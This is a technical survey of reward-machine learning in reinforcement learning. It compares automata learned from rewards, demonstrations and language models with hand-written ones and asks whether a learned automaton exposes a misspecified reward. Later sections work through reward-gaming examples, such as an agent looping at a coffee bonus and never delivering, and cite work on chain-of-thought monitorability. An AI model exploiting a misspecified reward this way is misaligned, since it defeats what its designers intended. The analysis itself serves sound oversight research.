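In the avoidance task, a million demonstrations still left one wrong machine. The task ends if the robot passes through the forbidden configuration after completing the first stage, but this machine stays in the same state. Ruling it out requires the robot to make this mistake and later return to an earlier configuration. The expert moves at random after the mistake, so any particular continuation is rare.

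The published version also includes a simulated two-joint robot arm and data from real mice. For the arm, a neural network trained for 20 million steps served as the expert, and the researchers divided the arm's positions and speeds into about 17.4 million discrete states. The mouse results are harder to judge because nobody knows a mouse's true reward machine, so the learned one can't be compared with it.

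### Raw trajectories without labels

The 2026 paper by Shehab and colleagues removes the labelling function as well. The observer sees only environment states and the expert's policy after each state trajectory. Two trajectories form a separating pair if the expert then acts differently in the same state.

The solver has to find the labels together with the transitions. New variables L(p, k) are true if environment state k has label p, and each state must have exactly one label. The transition matrix for environment state k is then the matrix Bₚ of whichever label the solver gives it:

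Mₖ = (B₁ ∧ L(1, k)) ∨ (B₂ ∧ L(2, k)) ∨ …

The solver multiplies these matrices along a state trajectory, as it did with the label matrices. If the number of labels is unknown, the number of environment states is a safe upper limit. A history length of |S| · u_max² is still sufficient.

The new method was tested on two tasks in a 4 by 4 grid with unreliable moves. In one, a robot repeatedly visits a pickup and a drop-off cell while avoiding four dangerous cells. In the other, it patrols four rooms in order. With histories of length 9, the solver found 12 solutions for the first task and 36 for the second, and they differed from the true machine only in the names of its states and labels. With the initial state and one label fixed, the patrol task has 3! = 6 ways to name the remaining states and 6 ways to name the remaining labels, which gives the 36 solutions.

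The learner labels each of 16 known cells by its effect on the machine. This differs from recognizing events in images, because the learner gains no way to label a new cell.

The number of state trajectories grows exponentially with their length. At length 9, the patrol task had 382,000 trajectories and about 414 million separating pairs, which took up almost 25 GB. The solver used only a random sample of the pairs.

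To avoid this, Shehab and colleagues let the learner choose which trajectories to extend:

1. Solve the problem for short histories and sample some of the machines that fit.
2. Look for pairs of trajectories, one step longer, that end in the same environment state.
3. For each pair, count how many sampled machines predict the same machine state after both trajectories and how many predict different ones. The smaller count is the pair's score.
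4. Ask for the expert's policy after the highest-scoring pairs. If the expert acts differently after the two trajectories, add the pair to the formula.
5. Solve again and repeat with longer trajectories until only renamings of one machine remain.

If 50 of 100 machines predict the same state for both members of a pair, and the expert behaves differently on them, the learner can eliminate those 50. If the expert behaves the same way on both, the learner can't eliminate any machines, because different machine states may have the same policy. A query can therefore rule out only the prediction that the states are the same, whereas a query in L* returns a reward that can contradict either prediction.

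With up to 250 queried pairs per length, the results were:

| Task | Starting length | Machines sampled | Trials that found the true machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and drop off | 3 | 100 | all 15 by length 12 |
| Patrol | 6 | 100 | 25 of 30 by length 13 |
| Patrol | 6 | 200 | 29 of 30 by length 13 |

Choosing pairs at random left an average of 378 candidates for the patrol at length 13. In the pickup task, it had ruled out almost no candidates by length 20. For the patrol, active selection reduced the memory for separating pairs to 0.15 GB and the total time from about 7,200 seconds to 3,500. Most of the remaining time was spent solving the initial problem for length 6.

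These savings depend on the learner being able to ask for the expert's exact action probabilities after any trajectory it chooses. A program can easily provide them, but a person would have to go through the same history many times to give a good estimate.

### Other ways to use demonstrations

In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) combine L* with inverse reinforcement learning. Each membership query tests whether a sequence of subgoals can complete the task. From the results, the learner builds a finite automaton and collects demonstrations of the sequences that succeed. The part of the program that learns the reward then checks whether the automaton helps to recover a satisfactory reward function. This check replaces the equivalence query in L*, and the process ends when the automaton passes.

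The yes-or-no answers contain information that a policy lacks. "Coffee, then office" completes the task and "decoration, then office" does not, so the automaton must separate success from failure even if the expert wanders at random after both. However, the learned reward can be satisfactory even when the automaton has a wrong transition, if that transition has little effect on the reward.

*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2022) starts from a reward program written by a person, with gaps for details such as how much a subtask is worth. A probabilistic learning algorithm fills the gaps from demonstrations, assuming the expert behaves optimally under some way of filling them. This avoids the search for hidden memory, because the person has already specified the structure. But filling the gaps can't add a stage of the task that the program leaves out.

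Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, point out that demonstrations usually contain only successes, while many methods for learning logical task descriptions also need failures. Shehab and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing action probabilities, but their method needs far more data than a person could provide by guiding a robot arm. Baert and colleagues also note that methods using only successes usually assume the propositions are known, and that learning them too remains difficult in continuous environments.

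### Habits, forgetting and experts who rarely err

Shehab and colleagues' method first searches for transitions and then for rewards. Only the reward step needs the expert to be optimal. The search for transitions works for any expert whose behaviour depends on the history through a finite machine, so the learned machine can include habits that the task does not require. For example, if an office worker always checks the mail after fetching coffee, out of habit, the solver adds a machine state for this habit, and the reward step may then attach a reward to the mail.

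A finite machine may also fail to describe the expert's memory. Suppose an expert has a 1% chance at each step of forgetting that it is carrying coffee. After n steps, it still remembers with probability 0.99ⁿ, so its average behaviour changes slightly with every step. Given exact probabilities, the solver would need another machine state for each step and would never settle on a machine. With a limit on the number of states, it would eventually report that no solution exists. A small sample would hide the problem because the differences would be too small to detect.

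Very good experts create the opposite difficulty because they rarely show what happens after a mistake. Suppose one of two moves is better by 1 unit of long-run value. With λ = 1, as in the 2025 tests with exact policies, the expert still chooses the worse move 27% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it does so about once in 22,000 decisions. The expert's preferences are then much clearer in the situations it reaches, but the demonstrations may never include a broken decoration. The learner can infer from the expert's detours that decorations are bad, but not that breaking one ends the task. After an accidental breakage, an agent trained on the learned machine could carry on to the office as if the delivery still counted.

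## Learned machines compared with hand-written ones

A person who writes the machine for the coffee task can include the rule that breaking a decoration ends the task, even if no expert has ever broken one. A learned machine contains that rule only if the data give evidence for it. Whether such an omission matters depends on what "as good as the hand-written machine" means. There are at least four possible standards:

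- **Rewards:** both machines give the same rewards on every attainable label sequence, as they did for Xu and colleagues' car.
- **Return:** an agent trained with the learned machine collects as much reward as one trained with the hand-written machine.
- **Size and readability:** the learned machine has about as many states and is about as easy to follow.
- **Transfer:** the learned machine also works in buildings or tasks that were not in its data.

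A machine can meet some of these standards and fail others:

| Learned machine | Same rewards | Same return | Similar size | Works in a new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for any visit to the office, in a building where the only way in leads past the coffee | yes | yes | smaller | no |
| Covers only the coffee-first order of the coffee-and-mail task | no | yes, if that order is shorter | smaller | yes, but sometimes by a longer route |
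| Has a separate carrying state for each of the first 50 coffees | yes | yes, after more training | no | yes |

Parac and colleagues describe the problem in the top row as a limitation of their method, Prob-IRM. They add that noise may accidentally help. A detector that falsely reports the office before the agent has reached the coffee produces an unsuccessful trace containing only the office, which is evidence against the one-state machine.

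### Agents trained with both kinds of machine

The Prob-IRM experiments include a baseline called Perfect RM, which uses a correct hand-written machine. Perfect RM tracks the machine state with the same belief update as Prob-IRM, so the two differ mainly in where the machine comes from.

On the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task, the learned machine led to about the same final return as the hand-written one at sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The water-world results were also close. When the agent had to visit A, B, C and D in order, the learned machine did about as well as the hand-written one at 1.0 and 0.9 but worse at 0.8. Parac and colleagues attribute this to one particularly difficult random seed. With five sets of maps, a single failed run can lower the average by a fifth, so the gap may reflect reliability more than typical performance.

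Learning the machine usually delayed convergence, and more noise lengthened the delay on the coffee task. An agent with the hand-written machine receives extra rewards for progress from the start. Prob-IRM begins with a machine that never leaves its initial state, so the agent has no guidance until a better one is learned. Prob-IRM also restarts the agent's policy each time it learns a new machine. It needed to learn a machine only once for the coffee task, but several times for the coffee-and-mail task.

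The reported returns come from training episodes, so they say nothing about transfer to new maps.

The earlier ISA experiments, which had no label noise, also compared learned machines with hand-written ones. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2019) found that the two performed similarly. In the longer 2020 paper, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues attributed a gap between the two to runs in which the automaton learner timed out. Almost half of the runs timed out on the task of getting a gem.

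Many other studies compare a learned machine only with agents that have no machine. For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that learned machines beat A3C, PPO and ACER. This shows that a learned memory is useful, but not how much better a hand-written one would have been.

Differences in return can also come from the policy learner. In the RM-VLM experiments, Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained two offline algorithms with the same hand-written machine and the same imperfect labels. When the task was to close and lock the drawer and window, the first algorithm succeeded in 53% of episodes and the second in 92%. When the task was to put the cube in the drawer, the first succeeded in 87% and the second in 61%. Researchers who compared two machines using only one of these algorithms could easily mistake an effect of the algorithm for an effect of the machine.

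### When the learned machine did better

The learned machine beat the hand-written one in one test by Parac and colleagues, who made the detectors for coffee, the office and decorations all noisy on the coffee task. They explain that false reports gradually move the agent's belief towards success under the hand-written machine, and that the learned machine slows this down.

Prob-IRM ends a training episode as soon as the delivered and broken states have a combined probability of at least 0.5 in the agent's belief. Suppose the sensor confidence is 0.8 and the agent is in start. A false coffee report moves 0.8 of the belief to carrying. A later false office report moves 0.8 of that to delivered, giving it a probability of 0.64. The episode ends, and the agent has received a reward of 0.64 for a delivery it never made.

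At this confidence, a false coffee report occurs about once in 213 steps and a false office report about once in 429. If the agent wandered for 500 steps without reaching either place, it would receive a false coffee report and then a false office report almost half the time. False decoration reports are more disruptive, because a single one gives "broken" a probability of 0.8 and ends the episode at once. Parac and colleagues' explanation covers only false successes, not these early endings.

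Reward shaping may also have contributed. Prob-IRM measures progress by the shortest path to the delivered state. As in ISA, this penalizes picking up coffee if the machine has a direct edge from start to delivered, as the hand-written one does. With a learned machine that lacks this edge, shaping would reward the same step. But the learned machine would also have this advantage when only the coffee detector is noisy, and it did no better than the hand-written one in that case, so false reports are the more likely cause.

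Parac and colleagues included Perfect RM as an upper bound, but it is perfect only when the labels are true. False detector reports can produce label sequences that could never occur in the real building, and two machines that agree on every sequence that can occur may respond differently to these. A person who knew how the detectors fail could also write a more cautious machine or raise the 0.5 threshold, but the experiments include neither alternative.

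When Parac and colleagues used linear classifiers as detectors, the learned machine did slightly worse than the hand-written one. They trained the classifiers on labelled observations from 1,000 random episodes and measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are right with the share of events found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The average score was 0.94 for coffee, but only 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Neither machine led to an optimal policy, so better detectors would probably have helped more than a better machine.

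### The cost of learning and the cost of writing

A hand-written machine needs no solver and no traces. Learning a machine adds solver time, which can be negligible for small machines. On the coffee task, Prob-IRM's solver took less than 0.01% of total training time at every noise level. On the water-world task with four colours, it took about 6% on average at a confidence of 0.8, and 31% in the worst run. The share rises on harder tasks because examples accumulate and the solver has to prove that no machine scores better.

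Exact methods without noise can be much slower. Hyde and Santos's solver took more than three hours to learn a four-state machine for patrolling four places, which a person could probably draw in a few minutes. State merging narrows this gap. Wu and colleagues' method took under a minute on the largest grid where they compared it with older methods.

Learning a machine also takes environment steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues' agent took 200,000 random steps before it learned its first machine, steps that an agent with a hand-written machine could have used to train its policy. Parac and colleagues show the delay in convergence only as curves. They also do not say how long the hand-written machines took to write, so their experiments cannot show when learning a machine takes less effort than writing one. The timeouts suggest that exact learners save little effort, because they work best on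 small machines, which are also the easiest to write by hand.

### Machines written by language models

A language model can also write the machine from a description of the task. Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared such machines with ones written by experts. They described twelve tasks to the model Gemma-4-31B, for example "Open both the drawer and the window", and added a description of the scene and its physical constraints. The model wrote a machine for each task ten times. A machine counted as equivalent to the expert's if both accepted the same minimal label sequences of up to 15 labels, with a similar test for the one task that repeats. The results were:

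| Propositions | What the model wrote | Equivalent machines |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's | One machine per independent subtask | 120 of 120 |
| The expert's | One machine for the whole task | 87 of 120 |
| Its own | One machine per independent subtask | 114 of 120 |

A program combined the machines for the subtasks. Without this program, the model failed in all 30 attempts at the three robot tasks that can be completed in several orders. In the six failures with its own propositions, the model produced malformed machines, such as ones with two possible next states for the same label. A program could detect that kind of error and prompt the model to try again.

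The test covers only sequences that end in success. If picking up a forbidden box should end the task in failure, a machine that kept running afterwards but never accepted would still pass.

Equivalent machines may also lead to different returns. For the grid of coloured shapes, the model generated six propositions, one per object, whereas the expert had used three colours and two shapes. The detector would then have to recognise different propositions and might make different mistakes. Parac, Ardon and colleagues did not measure this effect, because they trained all their policies with the expert-written machines.

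Writing the machine takes a few calls to the model, so most of the computation goes into detecting events. Labelling the images took about 30 GPU-hours for the grid, 70 for the robot scene and 125 for the 3D collecting game. Training one policy took between 2.5 and 8.5 GPU-hours.

Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had a language model write the event detectors as well, as Python code. A second model criticises each draft, and a person can correct the result. According to Parac, Ardon and colleagues, the detectors rely on the environment's source code, which would not be available for a real robot.

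With these machines, agents solved three long grid-world tasks on which every baseline failed, and learned to mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like game. None of the baselines in the main experiments used a hand-written machine, so the results show that intermediate rewards help, but not that the model's machines are as good as a person's. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also used another language model to score 1,000 other generated machines. Machines from larger models scored better, but a language model may overlook mistakes that it would make itself.

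ARM-FM also tests whether an agent's skill transfers to a new task. Each machine state has a written instruction, such as "Pick up a blue key", and the policy receives a numerical representation of the instruction's meaning. An agent trained on two tasks solved a third, made of familiar subgoals, without further training. The language model wrote a new machine for the third task, so only the agent's skill carried over.

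### What each source needs

Every source needs some way to detect events. The other requirements differ, and so do the likely mistakes:

| Source of the machine | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | Episodes that include successes and informative failures | Steps that the layout forces on the agent |
| Learning from an expert's behaviour | The expert's action probabilities or many demonstrations | Differences that do not affect what the expert does |
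| Expert author | A person who knows the rule and can write it as a machine | Cases the author did not think of |
| Language model | A description of the task, and usually of the scene | Rules that the description leaves out |

In the building whose only entrance leads past the coffee machine, a learner leaves the coffee step out of its reward machine. A language model told to "fetch coffee and bring it to the office" would include that step. But if nobody mentions the decorations, the language model has no reason to include a rule about them, whereas a learner can discover the rule after breaking a few.

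### Tasks with a known answer

Most of these experiments use grids or simple simulations, and most of their machines have no more than about ten states. Within that range, they support the claim that an agent can often do without a hand-written machine, with little disadvantage except longer training. They give much less evidence about transfer or about larger machines, for which solvers already run out of time.

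Researchers usually designed the task and its machine together, so the hand-written machine is correct by construction, and a machine learned from accurate labels can at best equal it. A larger simulation would not remove this limitation. The descriptions given to language models are also close to the answer. For example, "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle" already lists the stages in order.

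The argument for learning a machine is strongest when nobody can state the rule correctly. A fair test would give a human author and a language model the same incomplete description, give a learner only the rewards, and compare the three resulting machines in buildings new to all of them.

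## Whether a learned automaton exposes a wrong reward

A learned machine can reproduce every reward and still describe the wrong task if the reward is wrong. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes a true reward, which correctly implements what the designer intended, from a misspecified reward, which favours behaviour that departs from that intention. A reward can have the wrong size without being misspecified. If only a delivery earns a reward, giving 2 for it instead of 1 doesn't change what the agent should do.

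Watching an agent is often not enough to detect a wrong reward. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), an agent learns in a small environment with pits. When the reward for falling into a pit was 5, the agent headed for one because it had not yet learned a better plan. When the reward was 20, falling in was the best plan, as it is for any reward above 7.774. The agent's behaviour looked the same in both cases, and the researchers at first mistook the poorly trained agent for one with a wrong reward.

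### The argument for exposure and the objection

The argument that a learned automaton would expose a wrong reward has three premises:

1. The automaton represents the structure of the reward.
2. A person can read the automaton.
3. A fault in the reward appears as a missing path or an unwanted one.

Toro Icarte and colleagues support the first premise when they write that reward machines "expose structure in the reward function". For the second, *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) points out that people can draw an automaton as a graph, check each step by hand and trace the steps back to the training samples. They can also query it with a model checker. Abate and colleagues make the strongest claim, that a human can verify that the learned tasks "have no misspecifications".

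The objection is that a consistent learner copies the reward, including its faults. If the reward program rewards a delivery after a breakage, the machine that Xu and colleagues' JIRP learns from it will too. JIRP finds no counterexample, and the agent's return is high.

Both arguments can be right. A reader can find a fault of the reward in the machine only if the learner has copied it faithfully. But the machine contains no information about what the designer wanted, so the reader has to supply that. Abate and colleagues also claim too much, since they themselves prove that nobody can verify, in general, that a learned automaton is the true one. At most, a reader can check the part that the environment allows the agent to reach.

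If the reward is a short program, reading it is more direct than learning a machine from its output. A learned machine is more useful when the reward comes from something hard to read, such as a neural network.

### Four faulty office tasks

Suppose the designer wants one delivery of coffee to the office without any breakages, and the episode continues after the delivery. The reward could be wrong in these ways:

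| Fault | What the reward does | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored decoration | Pays for a delivery even after a breakage | No payment after a breakage |
| Unlabelled collision | Pays even if the agent has run into a colleague, for which there is no proposition | No payment after a collision |
| Mail shortcut | Pays for bringing either coffee or mail | Payment for coffee only |
| Coffee bonus | Adds 0.1 for every visit to the coffee machine before the delivery | Some encouragement to fetch coffee |

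Once the agent has broken decorations and still earned the reward, the learned machine stays in the same state when it reads the label for a broken decoration. A reader who looks for a rule about decorations will find none. But diagrams often leave out transitions that neither change the state nor give a reward, as in Xu and colleagues' drawing of the car's machine. Creus Castanyer and colleagues' instructions to their language-model critic even require such events to share a single "else" transition. Abate and colleagues' last step removes labels that have no effect. These simplifications make the machine easier to read but the fault harder to notice.

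The reader cannot detect the fault by counting states, because the intended machine and the faulty one both have three. A rule may also be missing only because the agent never broke a decoration, so the reader has to check the traces as well.

If collisions have no label, the learned machine can be identical to the intended one over the available vocabulary, in which case it shows no sign of the wrong reward. A better reward, one that is 0 after a collision, would make the traces contradict each other, and *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* warns that inference may then build larger and larger machines. That failure would reveal a gap in the vocabulary rather than a fault in the reward.

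If the agent discovers the coffee route first and never tries the shortcut of taking mail to the office, all its traces fit the intended machine, so JIRP does not revise it. A reader can see the fault in the reward only after the agent happens to take the shortcut and JIRP adds the second path to the machine.

L* would do better in this case. Its first table has a row for mail and a column for the office, so it queries this sequence. It could still miss a shortcut that required five particular labels. Printing the number of traces behind each transition would at least show the reader which parts of the machine are guesses.

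In the coffee bonus example, the learned reward machine has a loop at the carrying state that gives a reward of 0.1 for each further coffee. With γ = 0.99, stepping on and off the coffee machine forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5, while the delivery is worth at most 1, so the agent never delivers the coffee.

This is the best case for exposing a wrong reward, because a program can list every loop that yields reward without any information about what the designer wanted. A person still has to judge whether each loop is a mistake, since a patrol task is supposed to have one. Whether the agent follows the loop also depends on the size of the bonus. At 0.01 per visit, the loop is worth about 0.5, while a delivery to an office ten steps away is worth about 0.9. The agent therefore makes the delivery, although the diagram has the same shape as it would with a larger bonus.

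Some learners would hide the loop. ISA learns from how episodes end, so it would ignore the bonus. Xu and colleagues also describe a subclass of machines that give a reward of 1 for entering a final state and never return to a final state after leaving it. If each coffee gave a reward of 1, a learner restricted to this subclass would need a new state for every coffee, so the loop would appear as a long chain.

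### Finding the shortest disagreement

If someone can write the intended machine, a program can compare it with the learned one by building their product. Let the machines have transition functions δ and δ′ and output functions σ and σ′. The product starts from the pair of initial states. From a pair (u, v), label ℓ leads to (δ(u, ℓ), δ′(v, ℓ)), and the machines disagree if σ(u, ℓ) ≠ σ′(v, ℓ). The program explores pairs in order of how many labels it takes to reach them, so the first disagreement it finds gives a shortest label sequence on which the machines' outputs differ.

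For the ignored decoration, write c for coffee, o for the office and d for a decoration, and leave out the other labels. In the intended machine, a delivery and a breakage both lead to the finished state. The search visits these pairs:

| Labels so far | Intended machine | Learned machine | Disagreement on the next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | start | start | none |
| c | carrying | carrying | none |
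| d | finished | start | none |
| c, o | finished | finished | none |
| c, d | finished | carrying | o pays 0 in one and 1 in the other |

The answer is c, d, o, which gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 under the intended machine and 0, 0, 1 under the learned one. The search needed only five of the nine possible pairs.

A disagreement can occur even when the reward is correct. The 2018 and 2020 drawings of the coffee machine differ on {coffee}, {office, decoration}, a sequence that no walk through the building can produce. Adding the agent's cell to each pair excludes such sequences, but it requires a map and up to 108 × 9 = 972 combinations. The learner may also have filled in a transition incorrectly, which someone can check by carrying out the sequence in the environment and seeing whether the reward arrives.

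This method is also somewhat circular, since a designer who has the complete intended machine could use it as the reward. A partial description is more realistic. In *Automata-Based Automated Detection of State Machine Bugs in Protocol Implementations*, Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) combine a learned model of a program with small automata that each describe one kind of bug. This produces sequences that may reveal a bug, which they run on the real program to remove false alarms. In the office, one such automaton could describe "a breakage, followed later by a reward" without covering the rest of the task, but the designer would have to think of breakages before writing it.

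A person could also judge the disagreement without reading either machine. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a system that finds a concrete case where two candidate specifications give different results and asks the programmer which result is intended. In the office example, the question would be whether an agent that fetches coffee, breaks a decoration and reaches the office should earn the reward. The paper's experiments do not show how well people answer such questions, because a program with access to the right answer stood in for the user.

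### What a second source adds

When nobody can write the intended machine, another learned machine might take its place. The two machines must not be learned from the same reward, because they would share its faults. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues make a similar point about comparing learned models of different programs. The comparison can't reveal a bug that all the programs share, and somebody still has to decide which behavior is correct where the models differ.

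Comparison works well when one side is a trusted reference. Radboud University's *From Rhapsody to Dezyne* describes a Philips project that moved software models from an older tool to a newer one. The engineers learned a state machine from the code each tool generated, and an automatic equivalence check led them to two errors in the new models.

Demonstrations could help check a reward. Suppose an expert gives up after breaking a decoration. The expert then behaves differently after c, d than after c, so Shehab and colleagues' method must put the two histories in different machine states. A machine learned from the faulty reward puts them in the same state, and this difference points to the missing rule. The comparison should use behaviour, not reward values, because machines with different rewards can have the same optimal policy.

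However, this method recovers a reward that explains what the expert does, which may include habits the designer does not want or shortcuts the designer would forbid. If the expert is an agent trained on the faulty reward, its demonstrations contain the same fault. *Taxi* (2026) presents state machines drawn from the runs of AI agents that review code for security flaws. One diagram shows Gemini 3 Pro looping between locating code and reading code other than the flagged location. The diagram makes the loop easy to see but does not show whether a reward encouraged it.

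The inferred specification can be wrong even when the teacher knows the intended task. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), participants taught a robot to set a table according to rules they had been given. For the first task, the most likely specification matched the intended one for 14 of 21 participants, and for four others it differed by a single clause. The robot still set the table correctly in every test run, so testing its behaviour would not have revealed the errors.

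A language model can also provide a second source. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* describes a learner whose machine must be consistent with the traces and compatible with an automaton that a language model wrote. If a trace earns a reward that this automaton rules out, no machine can meet both conditions. The conflict would be a useful warning but would not show whether the reward or the language model was wrong.

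### Evidence from people who read automata

No one seems to have run a controlled test of whether people can find a wrong reward by reading a learned reward machine, or published a case in which someone did. Xu and colleagues write that the automaton from their query-based method, AFRAI-RL, lets a practitioner "more easily reason about what the agent is learning", but their experiments measure how fast the agent learns. Abate and colleagues also tested their method without human readers.

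The best-demonstrated cases come from software security. In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, De Ruiter and Poll used a version of L* to learn state machines from nine programs that implement TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. They inspected the machines by hand and found new security flaws in three of the programs. In GnuTLS, one message sent during the opening exchange led to a parallel set of states that should not have existed. The learned machine had 12 states before the developers fixed the program and 7 afterwards. *Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing* (2020) reports four serious vulnerabilities from a similar analysis of 13 programs that implement DTLS, a related protocol.

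These cases show that a learned automaton can expose bugs, but the conditions were unusually good. A public standard described the intended behaviour, any unnecessary state was suspicious, and the researchers could send any message at any time. Even so, inspection missed some bugs. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues later applied their automatic check to the same learned models of DTLS servers and found both the reported bugs and new ones. Some of the models in their study had hundreds of states, far more than most learned reward machines.

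In the closest controlled test, which used logical formulas, *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people whether a specification guaranteed that a team would win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that it did, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always approved would have scored about 50%.

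Participants usually misjudged specifications that allowed the team to lose, though they did much better on valid ones. This suggests that people inspecting a faulty reward could miss the fault. Presenting the specification as English text or a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

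A small automaton may be easier to check than these formulas, since a reader can follow one path at a time. But *Visual Designing and Debugging of Deterministic Finite-State Machines in FSM* (2020) reports, from teaching experience, that students struggled to check by hand what each state was supposed to mean once machines were slightly larger than toy examples.

A proper test for reward machines could adapt the design of *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025). In that study, researchers planted an event that made a simulated driver start behaving badly, and participants searched video clips for the trigger. For reward machines, researchers could plant faults like the four above and give some participants the learned machine, others the reward program, and others only clips of the agent.

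Evidence is also missing for reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict human preferences, because nobody seems to have published an automaton extracted from one. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applies other interpretability methods to learned rewards and warns that these methods are "not guaranteed" to reveal problems and could create a false sense of security. In principle, L* could use a reward model as its teacher, because the model can score any trajectory. Someone would still have to choose the events and construct a trajectory for each query, and the automaton would describe the model's scoring, including any differences from the preferences of the people who trained it.
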